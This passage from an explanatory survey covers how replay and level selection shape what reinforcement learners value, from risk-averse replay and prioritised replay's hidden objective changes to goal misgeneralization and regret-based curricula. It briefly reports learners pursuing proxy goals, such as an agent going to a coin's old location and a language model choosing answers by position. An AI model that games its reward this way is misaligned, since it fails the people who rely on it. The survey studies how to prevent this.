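Neither grid meets that assumption. The first has several gambles, and in the second every move from the squares next to the cliff carries some risk of a fall. Yet the learner became cautious in both. A likely reason is that the equations leave out how often the learner really takes a move. They treat every real step as if it used the move in question, whereas in a grid with 20 squares and four actions a typical move accounts for about 1% of real steps. If d is that share, the average reward the learner sees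 becomes

(20d − 100/k) / (d + 1/k)

| Number of gambles | Average reward by the paper's equations | If each gamble makes up 1% of real steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40 | −99 |
| 5 | 0 | −94 |
| 10 | 9 | −89 |
| 20 | 14 | −80 |

This correction greatly reduces dilution, and replay makes the learner far more pessimistic than the equations suggest. The learner is least cautious about the gambles it takes most often. If one of ten gambles makes up 25% of real steps, its average is −14. If the learner stops taking it, real experience no longer offsets the replays and the average falls towards −100. The values therefore depend on the learner's own behaviour, and the convergence proof does not account for this. Convergence seems to require that the frequency of each move settles too.

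### Bolder and more cautious agents

An earlier experiment changed behaviour by choosing which steps to store. In *Towards Learning Agents with Personality Traits*, Ramicic and Bonarini borrowed openness to experience, one of the five traits in a standard model of human personality. They used entropy to measure how varied a state was. They sorted the state's numbers, such as sensor readings, into bins and calculated −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of numbers in each bin. The entropy is 0 if all the numbers fall into one bin and 2 if they spread evenly over four.

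Agents high in openness favoured steps that raised the entropy, while agents low in openness favoured steps that lowered it. Each agent stored a step only if it changed the entropy in the favoured direction by more than the upper quartile of the latest 500 changes. It then trained a neural network on random batches of the stored steps. Both types had the same reward and learning algorithm.

In the Waterworld simulation, pieces of good and bad food drift around, and an agent earns +1 for touching good food and −1 for touching bad food. States with more food nearby tend to have higher entropy. The cautious agents, which were low in openness, touched much less bad food than the agents high in openness, but also less good food. Their overall score was higher in this setting.

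The pattern changed in Puckworld, where an agent should stay close to a fixed green point and away from a moving red one. Agents low in openness came closer to the green point on average, but also closer to the red one. Ramicic and Bonarini explain that high-entropy states usually contain the red point. Agents that stored steps into such states presumably experienced the penalty more often and learned to keep away. The same storage rule that had made agents bold around bad food made them more careful around the red point. A designer who chooses memories by a general feature such as entropy needs to know what that feature correlates with in the environment. The experiment compared the two types of agent only with each other, so it does not show how either differs from an agent with an ordinary buffer.

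### Limits of the method

Szlak and Shamir suggest that biased replay could serve "various demands and desired policy properties" besides safety. But when Q-values are stored in a table, replay can only change how often the learner sees each outcome of a move relative to the others. If every move has only one outcome, no replay weights can change the values that the learner settles on. For example, if a robot always breaks a vase when it takes a short cut, but its reward includes no penalty for broken vases, it will still learn to value the short cut for being quick, however often it replays the accident.

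Biased replay also cannot overcome the limits on what a single reward can express, because the learner still maximises ordinary expected return, though in an altered environment.

This kind of replay also makes the agent learn, in effect, the wrong probabilities for its environment. For a single gamble with v = 0.5, the paper's equations put the learned probability of losing at 0.7, when the true one is 0.4. If the gamble makes up only 1% of real steps, the learned probability is above 0.99. A designer could not use these Q-values to forecast returns or to check whether a policy stays within a risk budget. The third factor of the replay weights adds another distortion by making all next states that have followed the same move and reward equally likely in replay, even if one of them is very rare.

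Some false beliefs about probabilities can, however, be equivalent to a sensible attitude to risk. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) describes a method that learns from simulated steps and draws low-value next states more often than its model of the environment predicts. At each step, it searches a permitted set of changes to the probabilities for the most damaging one. The resulting values are exactly those of a risk-averse objective defined by that set. For example, if the set allows any probability to double at most, the chance of losing the gamble above rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The average outcome is then −60, which is also the average of the worst half of outcomes under the original probabilities.

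Under such a rule, the gamble is worth −60 whatever other risks exist. With Szlak and Shamir's weights, its value depends on how volatile unrelated moves are and how often the learner takes the gamble, so it is hard to say what attitude to risk their learner has.

Too much attention to bad outcomes can also stop a learner from finding good strategies. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) prove that methods that optimise only the worst returns can get stuck for this reason. Their algorithm samples episodes with harsh conditions but also optimises for the strategies that succeed in them. In tests on mazes, driving and resource allocation, it learned in some scenarios where a standard risk-averse method failed completely.

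### Replaying rare dangers in driving and robotics

Recent work on cars and robots also replays dangerous moments more often, but usually to give the learner enough practice with them rather than to exaggerate how common they are. In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), a simulated car trains on 1,300 real traffic scenes. A cost signal, separate from the reward, combines the average risk to all road users, the inequality of that risk and the worst possible harm. This cost is close to zero at most steps, so the learner would rarely revisit a dangerous step if it replayed its memories uniformly.

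Li and Okhrin use prioritised experience replay, but base a step's priority on errors in its estimated future cost as well as its estimated future reward. The algorithm replays high-priority steps more often, and makes each of their updates smaller to correct for this. At full correction, a step replayed four times as often as it would be under uniform replay gets a quarter of the weight each time. The caution comes from a limit on the cost, and replay helps the learner estimate that cost.

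Removing the priorities made a clear difference. With a cost limit of 1.0, the full system met the limit in training, and the version with uniform replay did not. Li and Okhrin then tested both on 75 new scenes and measured the risk to other road users:

| Cost limit | With prioritised replay | With uniform replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 |

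The risk varied widely around these averages, with a spread roughly as large as the averages themselves.

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest replay priority to moments when a human took the wheel, followed by near misses. Routine steps keep a small priority so that the car still learns normal driving, and the algorithm again corrects for the bias. In one simulator, the system had 0.75 safety violations per test episode, against 0.76 for its closest rival. In another, it had 12.38, against the rival's 11.25. The researchers tested the importance of several other parts of the system by removing them, but did not do this for the replay priorities, so these results give little evidence about the effect of replay.

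Another approach keeps safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and draws a fixed share of each batch from both, so that training includes both kinds even when one is rare. Dong and Guo (2025), in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, use it because a car that acts almost randomly early in training crashes constantly, and learning mostly from crashes could make it overly cautious. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, have the opposite concern: falls become rare as their simulated four-legged robot improves, and a network trained on almost only safe steps could forget earlier ways of falling.

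In both systems, the separate buffers train a network that predicts danger, while the policy learns from other data. Dong and Guo add the predicted risk to the policy's reward. Their system had a lower collision rate than an earlier learning method (0.1% against 0.19%) and shorter waiting times. A simple first-come, first-served rule had no collisions, but cars waited about four times as long.

Balanced batches can still make the predictor overestimate the risk of a collision. Dong and Guo draw half of each batch from trajectories that ended in a collision. If only 3% of real trajectories do, which is about the rate their training settled at, raising that share to 50% multiplies the odds of a collision in the training data by about 32. A predictor that fit this data perfectly would then predict a risk of about 25% for a situation whose true risk is 1%. Its output is therefore not a literal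 probability, though this may be harmless if the designer only needs to rank situations by danger.

Ju and colleagues' predictor estimates whether the robot will stay upright for a set period, and a filter adjusts the policy's actions when the estimate drops. Looking ahead matters because a bad foot placement may cause a fall only several steps later. Szlak and Shamir's weights would not account for such a mistake if its immediate reward were always the same. The filter worked best with a horizon of half a second. At one second, the predictor was harder to train and tended to predict falls too often, so the filter intervened more and returns declined.

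*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates rare dangers by training an adversary to disturb a simulated car at the few moments when a disturbance is most likely to cause a crash. The car learns from two buffers, one with normal driving and one with these attacks. Its collision rate was at least 22.66% lower than with earlier methods, though the gain may come partly from another component, which trains the car to act consistently under disturbances.

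*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. While a model reasons through a prompt, a second model checks each point in the text for harmful content. If it flags two consecutive points, the system stores the unsafe beginning of the reasoning in a replay buffer. The model then trains to recover from such beginnings. Because the current model generates these beginnings, the contents of the buffer change as the model's failures change.

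## How replay priorities change the objective by accident

Prioritised experience replay, the best-known way of choosing what to replay, can change what a learner prefers even when the designer, unlike Szlak and Shamir, only wants faster training.

### Replaying surprises to learn faster

In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), Schaul, Quan and colleagues wanted learners to spend their updates on the steps they could still learn most from. Their example was a row of n states. In each state, one action moves forward and the other ends the episode, and only the end of the row gives a reward. With 16 states, random play succeeds about once in 65,000 episodes, so the buffer fills with failures and uniform replay rarely draws a success. An idealised learner that always picked the most useful step needed exponentially fewer updates than one using uniform replay.

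No practical learner knows in advance which step will be most useful. Schaul and colleagues used the size of the prediction error δ, the gap between a Q-value and its target, as a substitute. Always replaying the largest error works badly, because noisy rewards keep producing large errors, and a step whose first error was small may never come up again. They therefore draw steps at random, with probability

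P(i) = uᵢ / Σ uₖ, where uᵢ = (|δᵢ| + c)^α

Here c is the small constant and α the power introduced earlier. A new step enters with the highest priority so far, and the learner then updates that priority only when it replays the step.

Schaul and colleagues acknowledged that uneven sampling "changes the solution that the estimates will converge to". To correct for this, they multiply each update by

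wᵢ = [ 1 / (N × P(i)) ]^β

where N is the number of steps in the buffer. At β = 1 the correction is complete. At β = 0.5, a step drawn four times as often as under uniform replay gets half the usual weight instead of a quarter, so it still counts double. Schaul and colleagues set α to 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training, on the hypothesis that a small bias matters little while the policy is still changing.

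In 2015, DQN with replay priorities based on ranking steps by error beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter because steps with large errors produce large updates.

### The same gradient from a different loss

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that uneven replay has the same expected gradient as uniform replay with a different loss. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, typically half the squared error, and its gradient determines how each step moves the estimate. Let gᵢ be the gradient for step i and uᵢ its priority:

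1. Prioritised replay draws step i with probability uᵢ / Σ uₖ, so its expected gradient is Σ (uᵢ / Σ uₖ) gᵢ.
2. Write λ for the average priority, Σ uₖ / N. The same expected gradient is then (1/N) Σ (uᵢ / λ) gᵢ.
3. This is the expected gradient under uniform replay for a loss whose gradient at step i is (uᵢ / λ) gᵢ.

With squared error, the gradient has size |δ|. Ignoring constants, the priority multiplies this by |δ|^α and the correction multiplies it by |δ|^(−αβ). The product, |δ|^(1 + α − αβ), is the size of the gradient when the loss is |δ| raised to the power 2 + α − αβ. With Schaul and colleagues' starting values, this power is 2.36, and it falls to 2 only when β reaches 1.

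The power matters because a Q-value should be the mean of its targets, and only squared error is generally minimized at the mean. Higher powers give outliers more influence. Suppose the buffer holds ten outcomes of one move, nine with a target of 0 and one with a target of 10, so the mean is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the power is 3, and the estimate q that minimizes the loss satisfies 9q² = (10 − q)², which gives q = 2.5. At that estimate, the error is 2.5 for each target of 0 and 7.5 for the target of 10, so replay draws the 10 a quarter of the time, and the average target in training is also 2.5.

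| Replay | Loss | Equivalent power | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Squared error | 2 | 1 |
| Prioritised, α = 1, β = 0 | Squared error | 3 | 2.5 |
| Prioritised, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Squared error | 2.36 | 1.66 |
| Prioritised, β = 1 | Squared error | 2 | 1 |
| Uniform | Absolute error | 1 | 0 (the median) |
| Prioritised, α = 1, β = 0 | Absolute error | 2 | 1 |

A learner with an estimate of 2.5 would choose this move over a certain reward of 2, although the move earns only 1 on average. If the rare outcome were −10, the estimate would be −2.5, and the learner would give up too much reward to avoid the move. Prioritised replay can therefore make the same learner take too much risk when a move has a rare large gain and too little when it has a rare large loss.

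As with Szlak and Shamir's replay, the bias disappears in a table of Q-values if every outcome of a move has the same target. But a neural network shares parameters between states, and if it cannot fit every state, the priorities also influence which states it fits well.

DQN usually limits the influence of outliers with the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to 1 and absolute beyond that. For large errors, the equivalent power is 1 + α − αβ, which is at most 2. Standard methods for continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints, use plain squared error. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute prioritised replay's poor results in those tasks to the bias towards outliers.

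### Matching the loss to the priorities

One possible repair, shown in the last row of the table, is to use absolute error with α = 1, which recovers the mean without importance weights. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that, among all combinations of loss and priorities with a given expected gradient, absolute error with matching priorities has the least noise, because every update has the same size.

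Constant-sized updates can overshoot when the error is small. Loss-adjusted prioritised replay (LAP) therefore uses the Huber loss and sets each priority to |δ|^α or 1, whichever is larger. Errors below 1 all have the same priority, so prioritisation leaves their squared loss unchanged. For larger errors, the equivalent loss raises the error to the power 1 + α, which never exceeds 2. The minimum priority of 1 also keeps steps with tiny errors from becoming very unlikely to be replayed.

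LAP has a counterpart with uniform replay, the prioritised approximation loss (PAL). Its loss is

½δ² / λ if |δ| ≤ 1, and |δ|^(1 + α) / [ (1 + α)λ ] otherwise

where λ is the average priority that LAP would use. The two methods have the same expected gradient, but PAL needs only a change to the loss.

LAP removes the bias towards outliers, but its estimate equals the mean only when α = 1. With α = 0.6, the estimate for the ten outcomes above is about 0.43, between the median and the mean. If the rare outcome were −10, the estimate would be about −0.43 and the true mean −1, so the estimate would understate the danger.

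Fujimoto and colleagues tested both methods on five simulated robots, with TD3 as the basic learner. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, the average scores over ten trials were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| TD3 with uniform replay | 6,437 |
| With prioritised replay | 5,629 |
| With LAP | 7,856 |
| With PAL | 8,266 |

LAP and PAL did about equally well on all five tasks. Since PAL replays uniformly, the improvement must have come from the change of loss rather than the choice of memories. On ten Atari games, however, LAP beat ordinary prioritised replay on nine, with a median gain of 25%, while PAL did worse than prioritised replay on six. Choosing what to replay seems to help by itself on these games, perhaps because some have rare rewards and long delays.

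### Outdated priorities and forgetting

The theorem assumes that every priority matches the current error, but most priorities in a real buffer are out of date. *Predictive PER* (Lee, Lee and Hasuo, 2020) linked this to two kinds of instability.

Priority outliers are steps whose priorities are far from the rest. New steps are one source because they enter with the largest priority ever recorded. That record never falls, while typical errors shrink as the learner improves. If the record is 50 and a typical error is now 0.5, then with α = 0.6 a new step is about 16 times as likely to be sampled as a typical old one.

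A priority explosion is a sudden burst of large priorities, which can happen when the learner enters an unfamiliar part of a game. The new steps crowd out older ones, and the network begins to forget what it learned from the older steps. If the policy gets worse as a result, it may no longer reach the situations it has forgotten and so be unable to collect those experiences again.

Lee and colleagues measured forgetting by the largest fall from a peak score, as a share of the gap between that peak and the lowest score in the run. Prioritised replay caused severe forgetting in four of five Atari games. They combined three countermeasures:

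- Each new step starts with a priority based on its own error.
- Priorities have to stay between 0.12 and 3.7 times a running average of the errors.
- A second network predicts the errors, and the predictions, which fluctuate less, set the priorities.

The first measure alone did not prevent severe forgetting in two of the five games. The full combination forgot less than ordinary prioritised replay in 42 of 58 games, and forgetting was about 23 percentage points lower on average. Peak scores during training barely changed, so the learner mainly got better at keeping what it had learned.

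### Tests against uniform replay

Prioritised replay can also go wrong because of how neural networks generalise. Mohammad Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, using a row of 50 states with a reward only at the far end, a task that should favour prioritised replay. They first had the learner estimate the value of each state under a fixed random policy. They tested both the full version of prioritised replay and a "naive" version that sampled steps in direct proportion to their errors, with no correction (α = 1, β = 0). They tried more than 50 combinations of settings, with 30 runs each.

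With a table of values, both prioritised versions learned faster than uniform replay. With a small neural network, the naive version's error rose sharply early in training before it fell. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which replay concentrates on the rewarded step, the network overestimates nearby states, and these estimates enter the targets for other states and create more large errors. Computing the targets from an older copy of the network reduced the spike, as it should if this explanation is right. But with a copy refreshed every 500 updates, the advantage over uniform replay was small.

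Mohammad Panahi's thesis of the same title (2024) reports the spike for most combinations of batch and buffer size. In one of its tests, the final reward had lopsided noise that averaged zero. Uniform replay reached a low error, but the naive version never learned the correct values and its error grew over time. Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect trouble here. The naive version in effect minimises the cube of the error, and lopsided noise can shift that minimum away from the mean even when it averages zero.

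Learning value estimates faster did not lead to better decisions. When the learner had to find its own way along the row, neither prioritised version beat uniform replay when values were stored in a table, and with networks the results overlapped too much to tell the methods apart. In four other control tasks, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, no prioritised version improved on uniform replay over 100 runs per method.

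Mohammad Panahi and colleagues also tried recomputing all priorities every ten steps and preventing the same step from appearing twice in a batch. Both changes helped the naive version find its way along the row when it used a table, but neither clearly helped with a network. Basing priorities on a learned estimate of the average error protected better against noise but did not generally beat uniform replay. All these tasks are tiny compared with Atari, so the results do not overturn the 2015 result, but they make it doubtful that prioritised replay is a safe default.

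### Replay in language-model training

Uneven sampling changes the objective when training language models too. Suppose a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, and let p be its pass rate on a problem, the probability that its answer is correct. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye et al., 2025) shows that sampling problems in proportion to a weight w(p) gives the same expected gradient, up to a constant factor, as sampling them uniformly and maximising the average of f(p), where f has slope w. This follows from the chain rule, since the gradient of f(p) is f′(p) times the gradient of p. A weight of 1/p, which favours hard problems, therefore maximises the average of log p.

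A model can score higher on this objective while giving fewer correct answers. Suppose the pass rate on a hard problem rises from 10% to 20%, and the pass rate on an easy one falls from 90% to 50%. The average pass rate drops from 50% to 35%, but the sum of the logarithms rises from −2.41 to −2.30. Xiong and colleagues chose the logarithm to direct more effort to hard problems, but a designer who samples hard problems more often just to save computation gets the same objective unintentionally.

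Methods with the same expected gradient can differ in practice, as with LAP and PAL. If a problem's pass rate is 10%, a group of eight answers has no correct one 43% of the time. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, however heavily its gradient is weighted. Generating more answers to the problem makes at least one correct answer more likely.

GRPO's objective differs from average correctness even without replay. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, found that GRPO maximises something close to the average of arcsin √p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) independently interprets GRPO-type algorithms similarly.

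*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) gives each problem a priority of p(1 − p), which is highest when the pass rate p is 50%. If problems came up exactly in proportion to this priority, an improvement from 45% to 55% would count about 2.8 times as much as one from 5% to 15%. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that GRPO already concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, which can stall progress on hard ones.

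Fatemi mostly selected the highest-priority problems outright. Problems that the model never solves have a priority of 0 and would not be selected again, so the method keeps them in a separate pool and periodically retests a few. It does the same with problems that the model always solves, to detect forgetting. Standard learning rates could also make training unstable because the favoured data produce larger updates, which is also why Schaul and colleagues had to lower theirs. In a small trial with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 problems, prioritised sampling beat uniform sampling at almost every point in 250 training steps.

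Yoo and colleagues use a replay buffer that favours answers with large advantages, and they deliberately left in the resulting bias. A full correction would make their method equivalent on average to uniform replay, which scored lower in their tests. They state that their update "does not recover the on-policy objective". If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is seven times as large in magnitude as that of each wrong answer, so replay draws it about 2.6 times as often with their setting of α = 0.5.

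This replay also changed the length of the answers, although the reward did not depend on length. The ratio of the average length of correct answers to that of incorrect ones was 23% to 34% higher than with plain GRPO. Yoo and colleagues conjecture that replay reinforces rare solutions to hard problems, which tend to be long. The method raised accuracy by 1.66 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter model, while two naive forms of replay did worse than no replay at that size. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain, and no run lasted more than 200 steps, so slower forms of instability could have gone unnoticed.

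A designer can keep the original objective by restoring the correction. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) samples prompts and answers unevenly for GRPO but divides each one's contribution by its probability of selection, which cancels the bias on average. It also rescales these weights to centre on 1 for stability, which only multiplies the objective by a constant.

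## Choosing training situations so that the intended goal is learned

A learner can acquire the wrong goal even when the reward is correct and replay adds no bias. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze. Going to the corner then earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner will run there skilfully in a new maze and ignore cheese elsewhere.

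Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In new situations, the learner keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Here, reaching the corner is a proxy goal, meaning that it leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels. The problem is not in the reward, which the learner receives only for reaching the cheese.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in levels where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position.

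### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose to prevent this by changing which levels the learner trains on. They classify levels by comparing the intended goal with a proxy goal:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one.
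- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there, which is optimal under the proxy goal but earns no reward under the intended one. A maze where walls block every path to the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy gets zero reward in it.

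Goal misgeneralization is a danger when distinguishing levels are rare in training but common in deployment. Their share of all levels is written as a in training and d in deployment.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with an objective based on regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return that the policy earns there. The minimax expected regret objective selects the policy with the smallest expected regret when an adversary picks the levels to make that regret as large as possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that an earlier definition of goal misgeneralization required a low reward without formally defining "low". Regret provides a reference point for "low" because it compares the policy's return with that of the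 optimal policy.

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so both theorems allow it to fall short by up to ε. The first also assumes returns between 0 and 1. If a ≤ ε, then some policy comes within ε of the best average training return but, in deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than d × C short of the best return on the intended goal. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most a.

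The second theorem covers every policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. Any such policy comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
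3. Its regret in deployment is an average of these regrets, so it is also at most ε.

Suppose the two goals call for different behavior in only 1% of training levels. A corner-seeking mouse then loses at most 0.01 of its average return, which is too little to matter if training is accurate only to 0.02. If 90% of the mazes in deployment have the cheese outside the corner, and the mouse earns 0 in them instead of 1, its average loss is 0.9. If an adversary picks only such mazes during training, the average loss there rises to 1, so the mouse cannot keep its proxy goal and still do well.

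The first theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it will happen. A learner may still learn to pursue the cheese, for instance because its network recognizes cheese more easily than corners. The second theorem doesn't require a perfect adversary. If the adversary is only within δ of the worst choice of levels, the bound becomes ε + δ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy whose return is within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

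The guarantee weakens when the learner cannot see everything about its level. Suppose in some mazes the cheese is behind one of two closed doors and the mouse may open only one. The mouse will fail half the time, so its worst-case regret is 0.5. Minimax regret then gives it no reason to reduce its regret below 0.5 in any other maze, even those where it could find the cheese every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a strict ranking could fix this, by minimising the worst regret first and then the regret in the remaining levels.

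### Scoring levels for replay

To apply any of this, an algorithm has to choose which levels to train on next. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) does this by adapting prioritised experience replay from single steps to whole levels. The method, PLR, runs the current policy on an old level to collect a new episode, rather than reusing old data.

After each episode, PLR gives the level a score:

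S = (1/T) Σ |Âₜ|

where T is the length of the episode and Âₜ is the estimated advantage at step t. The score is high when returns differ from the learner's predictions. It tends to be low for levels the learner has mastered and for levels it always fails, because both have predictable returns. Levels at the edge of its ability score highest, so training moves on to harder ones as the learner improves.

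PLR then ranks the levels by score and weights each by 1/rank, raised to a power. With the settings for the main experiments, that power was 10, which gives almost all the weight to the top level. Scores also go out of date as the policy changes, so PLR adds a staleness term, proportional to the number of episodes since the level last came up:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness)

With ρ = 0.1 and only three levels, the calculation might look like this:

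| Rank by score | Episodes since last played | Share from score | Share from staleness | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.1% | 30% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 60 | Under 0.01% | 60% | 6.0% |

The level with the lowest score comes up more often than the middle one because its score is older. On a benchmark of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, PLR raised the average return in new levels by 28% over uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games. PLR improved results only when it used both scores and staleness.

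These scores are not estimates of regret. If a corner-seeking mouse always misses the cheese in some maze and has learned to predict this, the maze's score is near zero, even though the mouse's regret there is as large as possible.

### Building levels that maximise regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced regret to this line of work. In unsupervised environment design, a person specifies what can vary between levels, such as the positions of walls and goals, and an algorithm chooses the levels. The paper's algorithm, PAIRED, trains a level builder and a second learner alongside the main learner. It estimates regret as the second learner's best return in a level minus the main learner's average return. PAIRED rewards the builder and the second learner for widening this gap, and the main learner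 for narrowing it.

A builder that only tried to minimise the learner's return could produce mazes with no way to the goal. PAIRED gives the builder no reward for such a maze, because both learners fail and the gap between their returns is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested return-minimising adversaries in their cheese maze. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes these adversaries kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did poorly even in ordinary mazes.

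PAIRED's estimate is unreliable if both learners seek the corner, because both then miss cheese that lies elsewhere and the estimated regret is again zero.

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) used regret to choose levels in PLR. Their method, robust PLR, draws random levels only to score them and updates the policy only on levels from its buffer. This means training on less data, but updates on random levels would pull the policy towards a good average instead of a small worst-case regret. Suppose a fraction p of training uses the highest-regret levels, the rest uses random ones, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Once neither the learner nor the level selection can improve by changing alone, the worst-case regret is within 2(1 − p) of the minimum. This bound is 0.2 at p = 0.9, but at p = 0.5 it is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret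 can't exceed 1 anyway.

Robust PLR still requires the best possible return in a level. One estimate of regret uses only the moments when the learner did better than predicted, but this depends heavily on the current policy. Another, called MaxMC, subtracts the return the learner now predicts from the highest return it has ever achieved in the level. A later method, ACCEL, adds exploration by making random changes to levels from the buffer and keeping the new versions with high estimated regret.

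### Tests in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared robust PLR and ACCEL with domain randomisation, the standard practice of drawing training levels at random from a fixed distribution. They used three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested each policy on 256 distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share domain randomisation needed |
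|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the mice trained with domain randomisation did well in non-distinguishing levels and competently pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. This confirmed that they had learned the wrong goal rather than become lost.

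In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. The adversaries selected distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they could calculate in these small mazes by finding the shortest paths. It then learned the intended goal in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000.

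Regret-based training took up to twice as long because it also involves playing levels just to score them. But extra training alone does not explain the difference. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually recovered when the researchers extended training beyond the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it to the performance most regret-based methods had reached after 200 million.

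The dish experiment's results also depended on an input encoding that favoured the proxy goal, giving the mouse six separate channels for the dish and only one for the cheese. With one channel for each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust when few levels distinguished the two goals.

Success on average can hide failures in particular levels. The researchers tested one mouse from each training setup with the cheese in 122 positions in a single maze. Mice trained with the stronger methods collected the cheese in more positions, but some of the mice still failed in certain positions.

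### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, domain randomisation outperformed ACCEL when ACCEL had to estimate regret from experience. It estimated regret as the highest return ever achieved in a level minus the current policy's average return, which works only if the learner has at some point done well in that level.

Opening a chest uses up a key, so a mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level. Suppose, leaving discounting aside, that a mouse wastes time hoarding keys in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, where it opens one chest on average and has never opened more. Its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, it has once opened three and averages 2.5, so its estimated regret is 0.5. An adversary that uses these estimates picks the level with many chests, where hoarding keys loses little reward. ACCEL then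 makes copies of such levels, which may be why it did even worse than robust PLR in this maze.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a similar problem in mazes with a locked door. In most random mazes the learner can reach the goal without the key, so the few that require it are both rare and hard. PLR performed extremely poorly with either of its usual regret estimates. Their replacement uses the learner's own predictions during an episode. At each step, it adds the reward collected so far to the discounted value of the current state. If the environment has no randomness and the predicted values are correct, then

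regret ≥ (highest such sum in the episode) − (predicted return at the start)

For example, a learner might expect a return of 0.2 at the start and 0.8 after it happens to find the key, then wander off without solving the maze. Ignoring the discount, its regret is still at least 0.6. With this estimate, PLR became the best of the replay methods in the locked-door mazes.

Mead and colleagues also trained a level builder that creates the maze as the learner explores it. The builder can then learn which parts of a maze caused trouble, instead of receiving one score for the whole maze. The builder outperformed the replay methods in the locked-door mazes, and by a wider margin when they enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Training took about four times as long.

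Another approach drops regret and favours levels with high "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate. Fatemi uses the same formula to choose problems for language models. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to select levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not yet mastered. However, selecting levels by learnability performed poorly in Mead and colleagues' locked-door mazes.

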